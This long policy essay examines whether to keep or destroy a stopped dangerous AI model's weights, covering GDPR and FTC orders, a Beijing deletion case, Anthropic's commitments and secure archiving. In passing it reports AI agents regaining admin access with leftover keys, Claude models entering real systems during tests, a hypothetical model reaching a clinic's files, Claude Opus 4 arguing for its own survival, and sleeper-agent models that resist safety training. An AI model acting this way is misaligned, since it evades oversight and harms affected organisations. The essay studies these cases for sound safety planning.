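New York's RAISE Act covers similar developers and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The legislature's 2025 bill would have made them keep detailed test records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. Lawmakers then rewrote much of the Act to resemble California's law, so developers should check the retention period in the amended text rather than in summaries of the original bill.

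### When personal data has to go

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lets an organisation keep identifiable personal data only for as long as the purpose of using it requires. In an AI project, that purpose is to train and test the model, so once the project ends, the developer must delete the data or have another purpose for keeping it. The GDPR also applies to companies outside Europe if they offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour.

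Article 17 of the GDPR lets a company refuse a person's deletion request where it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim. The GDPR also allows longer storage for scientific research, with safeguards such as replacing names with codes. Neither provision would justify keeping a whole training set in case it is useful later.

Weights are harder to classify. In *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data about people in its training set, either by extracting it directly or by querying the model, is insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

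The Board then considered models that developers had trained unlawfully. If the developer keeps using a model that still contains personal data, the regulator has to judge case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too. If another company takes over the model, that company should check how the developer trained it. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and the original breach doesn't make that operation unlawful.

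A regulator can respond to the breach with a fine or a temporary ban on using the data. It can also order the company to erase the unlawful part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model. The remedy has to be proportionate, so a regulator should not order a company to erase a model over a few names if a milder measure would work.

The anonymity test poses a risk when the model is hazardous, because finding out whether the weights have memorised anyone's data generally means running the model and trying to extract that data. The company would have to do this in isolation, like any other test of the model, and it may reasonably decide to treat the weights as personal data instead of running the model at all.

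### FTC orders to destroy models

The FTC has gone further than European regulators in practice. In several settlements it has made companies destroy models along with the data used to build them.

| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | Data to delete | Models and other products to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | A photo app misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Photos and videos from closed accounts; numerical descriptions of faces made without express consent | Face-recognition models and algorithms developed with users' photos or videos |
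| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | A weight-loss app collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent | The data collected illegally from those children | Models and algorithms derived from that data |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | A pharmacy chain's face-recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | Images collected for the system, including copies held by third parties | Algorithms and other products developed with those images |
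| Avast, 2024 | A security company sold browsing data after promising to protect privacy | Browsing data passed to its subsidiary Jumpshot | Products and algorithms that Jumpshot derived from the data |

WW, formerly Weight Watchers, also paid $1.5 million, and Avast paid $16.5 million. Rite Aid had to stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

An order's requirement to delete models can reach much further than the original offence. Everalbum's order covered face-recognition models developed with its users' photos, including those of users who had agreed. A developer that mixes a small amount of unlawful data into a large training run therefore risks losing the whole model and any derivatives. Records of which data went into which checkpoint might let the developer offer to go back to an earlier checkpoint trained without the unlawful data, instead of losing everything.

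These precedents have two weaknesses. All four companies settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could force them to destroy a model. The cases were also about how companies obtained or used people's data, not what their models could do. An order to destroy a model because it can design weapons or attack computer networks would need a different legal basis.

### Resolving a conflict item by item

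Suppose a US company with an office in Dublin stops a project called Kestrel. In internal tests, the Kestrel model planned working attacks on hospital networks. The company never released the model or used it for ordinary work. It had trained the model partly on 40 million patient forum posts copied without a legal basis. In the last test, the model reached the internet and read files at a clinic. The FTC has demanded documents about the incident and the company's privacy practices, and the Irish data protection regulator wants the forum posts deleted.

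The company has to decide separately whether to keep or delete the project's data, models and findings, and ask what each legal duty is meant to protect.

| Item | Reason to keep | Reason to delete | What to do now | When to decide again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal training data | Shows the FTC what the company took | The company had no legal basis for having it | Stop all use and lock it away in Ireland; ask the FTC to accept a list of sources, record counts and a small sealed sample | When the FTC agrees in writing; then delete the rest |
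| Weights | May show what the model could do and what it memorised | The Irish regulator could order erasure if the model contains personal data | Keep one encrypted copy offline; tell both agencies before deleting duplicates | When the FTC's case ends or the Irish regulator issues an order |
| Incident logs | Main evidence of the break-in | Contain the clinic's patient records | Seal the original; give investigators a working copy with names replaced by codes | When the last case ends; then remove patient details and keep the rest |
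| Safety report | Evidence, and possibly a Californian record | Very little, once patients' names are out | Keep the final version and the drafts | After five years or the end of the last case, whichever is later |

The FTC mainly needs to know what training data the company collected and how, so the conflict between keeping and deleting that data may be less sharp than it looks. The FTC may not need 40 million posts to establish this. A list of sources with file fingerprints could prove most of it, and a sealed sample could prove the rest. But the company can't decide this alone. If it deletes the posts and the FTC later wants them, it will have destroyed evidence during an investigation.

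The GDPR restricts handing personal data stored in Ireland to foreign courts and agencies. A legal hold requires the company to preserve the posts, which it can do without sending them anywhere. The company and the FTC can argue later over whether the agency may have them, but the company may well lose, because US courts don't generally accept foreign privacy law as a complete excuse for withholding evidence.

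The weights are the most difficult item. The forum posts are harder to remove from them than from a dataset, and a summary can't replace the weights if an investigator wants to test the model. Neither agency needs more than one copy, so deleting the duplicates reduces the risk of theft without losing evidence, provided the company first checks that the copies are identical.

If the Irish regulator ordered the company to erase the model while the FTC's hold was still in force, the company would have to raise the conflict with the authorities. It could ask the regulator to postpone the erasure, or ask the FTC to examine the model and then lift the hold. The FTC's own deletion orders usually let a company keep material that another agency requests or that the law requires, so a postponement would not be unusual.

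### Deleting without authority

Deleting a company's model without permission can be a serious crime, even if the model was never released and the engineer who deletes it considers it too dangerous.

In a Beijing case that ended in 2026, an algorithm engineer called Wang went to prison for erasing 89 terabytes of his employer's models and training data, according to 华龙网's *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026), which reprints an article from the newspaper of China's state prosecutors. Wang's department made short AI dramas. In July and August 2024 the company told it three times to move its files from an old computing cluster to a new one, after which staff would lose the right to use the old one. Wang replied that he had received the message.

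On September 3 he logged in to the old cluster anyway, with a password that still worked. He couldn't find his own department's folder, so he opened one that belonged to the games department, entered a command that deletes everything without asking for confirmation, and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before the company's technicians traced it to his computer. It deleted several models for generating 3D graphics, and the games department stopped all development for almost 20 days while it recovered most of the files.

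Wang said in his defence that he thought the company had abandoned the cluster and didn't know another department still had data there. Prosecutors found messages in which he discussed using the company's machines to train a model for an acquaintance. They argued that he deleted the files to make room for the model. A month after the deletion, he wrote that he would dare to do it again.

The prosecutors also had to show that an unreleased model was a "computer information system", which the criminal law protects. Their expert argued that the model didn't need to be on the market to qualify, because its training system already worked and processed data automatically. In March 2026 the court accepted the prosecution's case, sentenced Wang to five years and ten months, and ordered him to pay a little over 204,000 yuan (roughly $30,000), which included the cost of the computing power used in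 the recovery. 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026), citing China's top prosecution office, reports the same sentence. A higher court rejected his appeal on June 26.

Wang wasn't trying to protect anyone, so we can't tell from the case how a Chinese court would treat an engineer who was. A good motive might shorten the sentence, but the engineer would still have acted without permission, and deleting a model because it is dangerous would be hard to present as an accident.

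US law is similar on this point. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT administrator who had deleted more than 600 of his employer's files before quitting. He argued that deleting files was part of his job, but the court held that permission to delete some files for work did not authorise him to damage the system on purpose.

The company can prevent most of this with ordinary controls. Wang's employer had told staff that their access would end but hadn't disabled his password, and prosecutors later advised the employer to improve its access controls and backups. When a project is stopped, the company should cancel the team's deletion rights on the first day and require at least two people to approve any deletion in writing, one of them a lawyer who has checked the list of legal holds. In California, staff who think the company is keeping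 something too dangerous to keep have a better option than deleting it, because SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

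## Deciding whether to keep or destroy the weights

If the law doesn't require a developer to keep or delete a stopped model's weights, the best choice is usually to keep one copy offline for a fixed period, long enough to find out what went wrong, and then delete it. Destroying the weights immediately makes sense if a theft would be catastrophic and the developer can't protect them from likely thieves. Keeping them indefinitely makes sense mainly when a thief could get an equally capable model elsewhere.

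### The case for destruction

The longer a developer keeps the weights, the more chances thieves have, and even good security has known limits. For example, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, set a security standard in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The standard covered theft by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees, but not by government hacking programmes that target Anthropic specifically or by about ten other groups with similar resources.

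Anthropic reasoned that such a model shouldn't add much to what those attackers can already do. That may be true of a model that mostly helps amateurs, but it is much less reassuring for a model that a developer stopped because it could break into well-defended systems by itself. Many governments would like to have a model like that. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists protection against the world's best-resourced attackers as a goal for "moonshot" research.

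Stored weights can't escape on their own, but another model running on the company's network could copy them out or start them up. This is not pure speculation, since OpenAI's agents used leftover keys to regain administrator access in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them real access. Getting into a poorly defended system is much easier than copying out terabytes of encrypted weights, and none of these models could have reached a drive in a safe. A developer that relies on network settings alone has less reason to be confident that its weights are secure.

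The company's own future managers may be a bigger risk than either. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A manager could use nearly the same argument to justify reviving a shelved model when a competitor releases something similar. If the weights have been destroyed, the company has to train the model again, which costs money and gives other people time to object.

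Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, uses some of these worries in *On model weight preservation* to argue against promising preservation at all. He was responding to Anthropic's promise in November 2025 to keep the weights of its released models. He imagines that somebody discovers, some time after one of those models is released, that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons, attacking computers or improving itself. Developers had often found new abilities months after a release, and he points out that a capable enough model could hide them during testing.

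Anthropic would then have to shut the model down fast, and Häggström suggests putting gasoline in data centres' sprinklers for this purpose. If the danger were severe enough, he thinks keeping the weights might be "unacceptably reckless", because an outsider could steal them, or the model or one of its "cousins" could copy them out. Anthropic would have to break its promise to keep them, and if such a situation is plausible, it shouldn't have made the promise.

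This is a strong objection to an unconditional promise, but a weaker argument for deleting the weights immediately, since the developer can disconnect the storage first.

### The case for keeping

People often find out what a model did long after it did it. Anthropic disclosed three of its four incidents on July 30, 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 test transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and staff didn't find the fourth incident until August. It had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. An investigator could have rerun the early version in August only if Anthropic had kept its weights through the seven months when nobody knew it had done anything wrong.

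Old models are also useful for comparison. OpenAI learned more from the trap it set for Astra because it could still run GPT-5.6 Sol through the same test. Even Häggström considers this argument for keeping old models fairly uncontroversial.

A dangerous model can also help people build defences. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) argues that researchers need deceptive models to develop good detectors for them, just as virologists need viruses to develop antiviral drugs. This is a good argument for keeping some dangerous models, but not necessarily the one in question, because researchers can often build and study a smaller, weaker model with the same fault.

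The argument for keeping the weights is stronger when the fault appeared by accident. Starace and colleagues cite experiments in which models from several companies strategically deceived people without being trained to. A developer that doesn't know what caused a fault can't be sure of reproducing it, so the original model may be the only example available to study.

A developer that keeps a dangerous model may not be able to train the danger out of it, at least when the danger is deception. In the "sleeper agents" experiments that Starace and colleagues discuss, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to misbehave when they saw a particular trigger, then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training methods. None of the methods worked, and one taught the models to hide the behaviour better. A developer should therefore treat a retrained version of a dangerous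 model as dangerous until it has good evidence otherwise.

The most disputed reason for keeping a model is the model's own welfare. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* says models might have morally relevant preferences about being retired, but calls this the most speculative of its four reasons for preserving weights. The other three are that some users are attached to particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, and models that expect to be replaced sometimes behave badly. In fictional test scenarios, for example, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and took harmful actions when it had no other option.

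The programmer Simon Willison dismissed the welfare argument as "bizarre science fiction", though he was entirely in favour of archiving weights for other reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes Willison in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* and disagrees. He thinks that future models will learn from their training data how developers treated earlier ones and will act accordingly, whether or not any of them has feelings. Häggström accepts that welfare deserves some precaution but rejects keeping weights to avoid provoking a model. He argues that a company that has to choose its policies to avoid angering an AI should never have built that AI.

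Developers can keep an ordinary retired model's weights as a precaution without settling whether the model has moral status, because storing them costs almost nothing. But if a model could help someone kill people, keeping its weights carries the risk of a serious attack. Storage does not benefit the model now and only preserves the chance of treating it better later. That chance would have to be worth a great deal to outweigh even a small risk of such an attack on people, whose moral status nobody doubts.

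Deletion can't be undone, so a developer who is unsure has a reason to wait. But the weights could be stolen while it waits, which is also irreversible. Waiting is worth that risk only if the developer expects to learn something that could change its mind.

### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic has made public promises both to delete weights and to preserve them, and the promises have changed.

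Version 2.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from March 31, 2025, covered models that needed stronger security than Anthropic could provide right away. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve a temporary measure that gave the same level of assurance, such as storing the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. If no such measure was good enough, Anthropic promised, "we will delete model weights", though it said this should rarely be necessary.

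Anthropic promised to delete a dangerous model only if the company could not protect it. That is a sensible test, but it made deletion very unlikely, because almost any developer can protect a model by storing it on a drive in a safe.

On November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models "deployed for significant internal use" from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. This is the promise Häggström objected to. When Anthropic retires a model, it will also interview the model about its development and use, and keep the record with the weights.

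The two promises would have conflicted if Anthropic had found that it couldn't secure a released model, since one required it to delete the weights and the other to keep them. Version 2.2 of the policy was in force by the time both promises applied, and the change log mentions no change to the deletion clause in that version. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2, has no clause about deleting weights. Anthropic most likely removed the clause in the complete rewrite of February 24, 2026, since the log describes later changes in some detail and doesn't mention the removal. The two promises therefore probably overlapped for 16 weeks.

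In its newer policy, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to make its models safer, and it promises to delay in some circumstances that depend on what its competitors are doing. However, a pause would leave the existing weights in place.

Anthropic has also softened its promise to preserve weights. The constitution it wrote for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants its models to have, makes an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete the weights. This partly answers Häggström. The legal duty is only an example, so a severe danger might also count, but Anthropic would decide whether it did.

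In the same passage Anthropic says that it will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist. Mowshowitz had asked for something like this, because otherwise the models' survival would depend on the company's. The request is reasonable for a harmless model, but the end of the company is probably the worst time to still have the weights of a hazardous one, since the security staff will be leaving and creditors will be looking for things to sell.

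The promise protects the models that people use most, so many research models fall outside it.

| Model | Does Anthropic's promise cover it? |
|---|---|
| A released model that later turns out to be dangerous | Yes, except in "extreme cases" |
| An unreleased model that staff use heavily | Yes |
| A finished model that the company is holding back | Only if staff use it significantly |
| An early version of a model that the company later released | Unclear, because Anthropic promised to keep "models" and did not mention checkpoints |
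| A model that the company stopped partway through training | No |
| A model that researchers trained to misbehave for an experiment | No, unless it also went into significant use |

Anthropic doesn't define "significant". The clearest example is a model known only as Model 2. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes it as heavily used inside the company for writing software and automating engineering work, so Anthropic would have to keep its weights. But if Anthropic stopped a project as hazardous before staff had used the model for anything except testing, it could delete the weights immediately without breaking its commitment.

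### Models that researchers make dangerous on purpose

Safety researchers sometimes train a model to be harmful to measure how harmful it could become. These models need a separate decision because the researchers know exactly how they made them and can usually recreate them.

In 2025, OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, the downloadable model that Sam Altman had delayed for more safety tests. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so testing only the original version would have missed risks that further training could create. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with good technical skills and a computing budget of up to seven figures in dollars.

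The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it could still perform as well as before on general tests. They then trained it to do better in two dangerous fields. For biology, they gave it a web browser and practice problems, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by another model. For hacking, they used 264 puzzles from security competitions.

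The results were fairly reassuring. OpenAI compared the harmful version with o3, a model it had already judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the harmful version beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It scored below o3 on all the hacking tests, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached "High" in either field. OpenAI released the ordinary version and kept the harmful ones to itself rather than deleting them.

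OpenAI would lose very little by deleting the weights. It has the scores, the training recipe and the original model, so it could repeat the training if it ever needed to.

But deletion wouldn't protect anyone much either. The original gpt-oss is public, and removing its refusals is relatively easy, as people had already published "uncensored" versions of many other open models. The specialised training is harder to copy because it used OpenAI's own software and some private data. A thief would save perhaps a million dollars and a good deal of skilled work, and get a model only slightly better at biology than others then free to download. On balance, OpenAI should delete the harmful versions because it has so little reason to keep them. The details of the training method need more care than the weights, and Wallace and colleagues published only an outline of it.

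The decision is different if the original model is secret. Suppose a company trains a harmful version of a powerful unreleased model, tests it and deletes it, but leaves the original on an ordinary server. Most of the danger remains, because anyone who steals the original can repeat the harmful training for a small fraction of what the model cost to build.

Starace and colleagues propose a rule for such experiments when they involve deception. They sort projects into four levels modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for germs. Each project is scored from 1 to 4 on each of five questions, such as how severe the harm could be and whether anyone could reverse it, and the highest score decides the level. From level 3 upwards, researchers must be able to shut the work down. For a trained model, this includes being able to delete its weights "from all authorized locations" and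 revoke access credentials.

The rule requires only that researchers be able to delete the weights, so it is compatible with Anthropic's promise to preserve some models. It is useful even to a developer that never deletes anything, because meeting it requires knowing where every copy is. It can't help with stolen or forgotten copies.

It would also apply to a lot of ordinary safety research. Starace and colleagues put the sleeper agents at level 3 and an experiment on models that tampered with their own rewards at level 4. They scored only eight studies, did all the scoring themselves, and offer the framework for voluntary use, so it is not yet an accepted standard. But requiring the ability to delete seems a better general rule than requiring either deletion or preservation in advance.

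### Smallpox, horsepox and re-creation

Biologists have argued for decades about whether to destroy something dangerous that others might be able to make again. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and since then two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, have held the only authorised stocks of the virus. In 1996 the organisation's member states recommended destroying both stocks in June 1999. In 1999 they postponed this until 2002 at the latest. In 2002 they let research on drugs, vaccines and tests continue and set no new deadline.

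Re-creating smallpox became realistic in 2016, when a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta built horsepox, a close relative, from DNA pieces ordered from a commercial supplier. The work reportedly cost about $100,000. Horsepox is not a serious danger to people, but the genetic sequence of smallpox has been public since the 1990s, and a skilled team could probably build that virus in a similar way.

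Destroying the stocks would still remove the easiest way to get the virus, even if it can also be built. Building it takes money, rare skills and a supplier that doesn't ask questions, whereas someone who steals a vial has the virus that day.

The possibility of re-creation also weakens the case for keeping the stocks, because destroying the virus is less irreversible if defenders can rebuild it when they need it. Whether re-creation favours keeping or destroying the stocks therefore depends on who can do it more easily.

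The developer of an AI model can normally retrain it, which favours destroying the weights. A retrained model is close enough to the original for testing defences, but an investigation into why a particular model broke into a particular company needs the original weights.

Stored smallpox has become more dangerous because countries stopped routine vaccination and fewer people are immune each year. A stored AI model, by contrast, usually becomes relatively less dangerous as other developers catch up and defenders fix the flaws it could exploit. Waiting is therefore often safer for AI than it was for smallpox, as long as nobody steals the weights early on.

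The smallpox case also shows that inventories can be incomplete. In 2014, staff clearing out a storeroom at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s. If both official stocks had been destroyed in 1999 as planned, the world would have believed for 15 years that the virus was gone.

### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows which facts matter most. All the inputs here are invented.

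Suppose thieves have a 1% chance of stealing the weights in any year. The chance of no theft in ten years is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so the risk of a theft in that time is 9.6%.

Suppose also that a theft would do $1 billion of damage, and that research on the model is worth $30 million in the first year, with its value halving each year after that. Over ten years, the research is worth about $60 million and the expected loss from theft is 9.6% of $1 billion, or $96 million. Keeping the model for ten years therefore has an expected net loss of about $36 million.

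If the developer keeps the weights for two years, the research brings in $45 million and the expected loss is $20 million, so the developer ends up $25 million better off, on average, than if it had deleted them at once. In the third year the research would be worth only $7.5 million, less than that year's expected loss of nearly $10 million, so the developer should delete the weights at the end of the second year.

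The table changes one input at a time. The results are in millions of dollars, compared with deleting the weights immediately.

| Damage from a theft | Research value in year one | When thieves could get an equal model elsewhere | Keep for 2 years | Keep for 10 years | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $30 million | After more than 10 years | +25 | −36 | Keep for 2 years |
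| $100 million | $30 million | After more than 10 years | +43 | +50 | Keep for 10 years |
| $10 billion | $30 million | After more than 10 years | −154 | −896 | Delete now |
| $1 billion | $90 million | After more than 10 years | +115 | +84 | Keep for 2 years |
| $1 billion | $30 million | After 2 years | +25 | +40 | Keep for 10 years |

The last row assumes that a theft does no extra damage once thieves can get an equal model elsewhere. This assumption alone makes ten years of storage the best choice instead of the worst. It doesn't hold if a rival has an equal model but keeps the weights secure, because the likely thieves still can't get them. If the rival publishes the weights for download, thieves have little reason to steal the old model.

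Nobody knows the real chance of theft, and a developer will be tempted to pick a convenient number. The developer can instead calculate how low the chance must be for keeping the model to be worthwhile. In the first row, the first year of research is worth $30 million and a theft would cost $1 billion, so keeping the model for that year pays off only if the chance of theft is below 3%. People who can't agree on an exact figure may still agree on whether it is above or below 3%.

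The example leaves out accidents during research, a later decision to revive the model, and the model's own interests. It also treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equal to a moderate loss, which is hard to defend if the enormous loss is thousands of lives. For a model that could help cause a pandemic, a developer should give the worst case much more weight than the example does.

### Offline storage with an expiry date

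The two-year result is a version of an idea from a reader's comment on Häggström's article. The reader suggested keeping the dangerous model in a maximum-security facility with no network connection, letting safety researchers study it there for a while, and setting a date for permanent deletion. This plan meets most of Häggström's objection because it limits how long anyone has to guard the weights. It also gives investigators most of what they want, since they will probably learn the most in the first year or two.

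Keeping the weights for a limited period before deleting them does little for model welfare, because the model is still deleted. A developer that takes welfare seriously might find this hard to accept. The developer could extend the period for moderately dangerous models, but would need another approach for the most dangerous ones.

Deadlines for destroying weights tend to slip. Governments twice postponed destroying the remaining smallpox virus stocks, each time for a respectable scientific reason, and researchers will always have another worthwhile experiment to propose. A company will also be tempted to extend the deadline because the model might become valuable again. The weights should therefore be destroyed automatically on the set date unless someone outside the project approves an extension in writing, for a named piece of research and with a new end date. Only a legal hold should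 delay destruction without that approval.

The retention period for the weights should start when researchers can begin work, not when the company stops the project. Otherwise a slow investigation could use up the whole period before anyone has run a test.

### Who should decide, and what should change the decision

The people who built the model should give evidence but shouldn't decide whether to keep the weights, because they may want to save years of work. The company's leaders also have a conflict of interest. They might keep a hazardous model because it could become a product, or delete it because it is embarrassing evidence.

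Chief executives currently make similar decisions. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, could delay the company's newest model again if he isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January. It is reasonable to leave that decision to a chief executive, who can reverse it the following week, but deleting a model's weights is permanent.

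Anthropic's policy offers a better template for such decisions. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve its risk reports. But if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, Anthropic also requires explicit approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. A company is likely to use the same argument to revive a stopped model, so it makes sense to require the same approval for keeping one beyond its expiry date.

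A small panel could make the first decision. It should include someone from security who can estimate the risk of theft, a safety researcher who can say what is left to learn, a lawyer who has checked the legal holds, and at least one outsider with no financial stake in the company. If the members can't agree, the weights should stay offline until the next review, because the panel can still delete them then.

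Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. At present, doing so is mostly voluntary. A regulator would be a more credible judge than a panel the company appoints, especially for the most dangerous models, but it would need the power to see all the evidence and staff who can assess it.

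Whoever decides should write down in advance what would change the decision. These developments would justify deleting the weights early:

- Someone has tried to get into the storage, or a person with access has become a security risk.
- Testers discover that the model is considerably more dangerous than they had thought.
- Investigators have finished, and another team has checked that their records are complete.
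- The company is about to be sold or go bankrupt, and no trustworthy institution will take over the weights.

Others would justify keeping them for longer:

- A new lawsuit or investigation begins.
- Somebody discovers an earlier incident that may involve the model.
- A suspected stolen copy turns up, and investigators need the original for comparison.
- Another developer publishes an equally capable model for anyone to download.

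If similar models are already available, there is much less reason to destroy the weights, but that does not justify using the stopped model. A model that broke into other companies' systems without permission could do so again.

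## Storing a dangerous model safely

The safest way to store a dangerous model is to encrypt the weights, keep them in a vault on a drive or tape that no network can reach, and split the decryption key among people who have no access to the vault. Ordinary equipment is enough for this. Harder problems arise later, when researchers want to run the model or the company that holds it changes owners.

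### Building the archive

The first step is to delete surplus copies, because a thief can steal a less secure copy however well the main one is protected. This is one of 38 ways to steal a model listed in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a guide by the US research organisation RAND based partly on interviews with security experts.

A developer should keep two encrypted copies in different buildings, because a single drive can fail. The second copy adds little risk, since a thief can't read it without the key. Staff can delete all other copies once they have checked that these two are complete and that no legal hold covers the rest.

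The archive also needs the software and settings used to run the model, or the weights may be useless in a few years. Storing them with the weights makes a theft slightly worse, but RAND points out that a thief might be able to work out a model's design from the weights anyway.

RAND expects 256-bit encryption at all but the lowest of its five security levels. Nobody can guess a key of that length, so the security of the archive depends on who holds the key. The people who look after the tapes should not hold any part of it, and the key holders should not be able to enter the vault.

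This separation also protects against well-meaning employees. RAND warns that spies rarely admit who they are, and may invent a story to appeal to an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast. Someone who worked on a stopped project might hand over a copy of the model, believing it was going to a regulator.

Magnetic tape is better for long-term storage than solid-state drives, which can lose data when left without power. If researchers need the model often, the company can keep it on an isolated computer that does nothing else, with its Wi-Fi hardware removed and its USB ports blocked. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposal for defending models against the most capable governments, adds physical limits on how much data can cross the boundary around the weights. These limits should keep the weights from getting out even if every other measure fails.

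The company should log every visit to the vault and every use of the key, and neither the storage staff nor the key holders should be able to edit the log. For its fourth security level, RAND recommends protecting such logs with hardware, such as a cable that carries data in only one direction.

Staff also have to check that the archive still works. Decrypting it for every check would expose the weights, so they should record a fingerprint of the encrypted file as well as one of the original. The storage staff can then check the tapes every few months without the key. Once a year, the key holders can decrypt one copy on an offline machine and compare its fingerprint with the original's. The label on each tape should give the date for review or destruction, so that the archive isn't kept only because people forgot about it.

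### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each level by the attackers that it should probably stop. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Basic encryption; a log of who opened the weights |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; guarded data centres |
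| 3 | Criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and disgruntled employees | A few central storage locations; several people must approve each new copy |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; no phones nearby |
| 5 | The few operations that the most capable governments treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network; armed guards; nobody works alone |

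RAND offers the levels as a rough guide, not a standard. Its experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority government operation.

In 2024 RAND judged level 5 to be out of reach. That judgement applies less to an archive, because RAND assumed that companies need to keep their models online for customers. Much of the missing technology was hardware that could serve customers without exposing the weights. A stopped model has no customers, so its developer can meet RAND's requirement for complete isolation on the first day by putting the tapes in a vault. The developer would still need the guards, carefully vetted suppliers and eight independent layers of defence that RAND wants at that level.

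The right level depends on who would want the model. Level 3 may be enough for a model that mostly helps amateurs build weapons. Anthropic's 2025 security standard covered roughly the same attackers as level 3. A model that can break into well-defended systems would attract governments, so its developer should aim for at least level 4.

Few companies seem to protect their working models that well. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 or moving into level 3. If that guess is even roughly right, moving a model from a company's servers to a good vault would make it much safer.

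### Splitting the key

If the company encrypts the weights, it mainly has to guard a key short enough to write on a card, instead of terabytes of data. But if only one person has the key, that person can steal the model, or lose the key and make the model permanently unrecoverable.

Even professional cryptographers can lose a key. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* describes how the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void its 2025 election because one of three trustees had lost his part of the key, and the system needed all three parts to count the votes. The association then changed its rules so that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result, according to heise online's *Key gone*.

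The usual way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 42, and any three of five people should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random curve that starts at 42, such as y = 42 + 5x + 2x², and gives each person a different point on it.

| Holder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share (y) | 49 | 60 | 75 | 94 | 117 |

Only one curve of this type passes through any three of the points, so any three holders can work out its value at x = 0, which is the key. For the first three holders, the calculation is 3 × 49 − 3 × 60 + 75 = 42. Two holders can't do this, because many curves pass through their two points. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic based on remainders, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

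Now suppose that each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share, independently of the others. The company loses the archive if three or more shares disappear:

- Exactly three shares: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.1128%
- Exactly four shares: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.0030%
- All five shares: 0.05⁵ = 0.00003%

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three of the five holders, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. The total is about 0.12%, or roughly 1 in 860.

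The next table compares this with other ways to split the key. The last column assumes that thieves have a 5% chance of getting each share, again independently.

| Shares needed | Chance of losing the archive | Chance that thieves get enough shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
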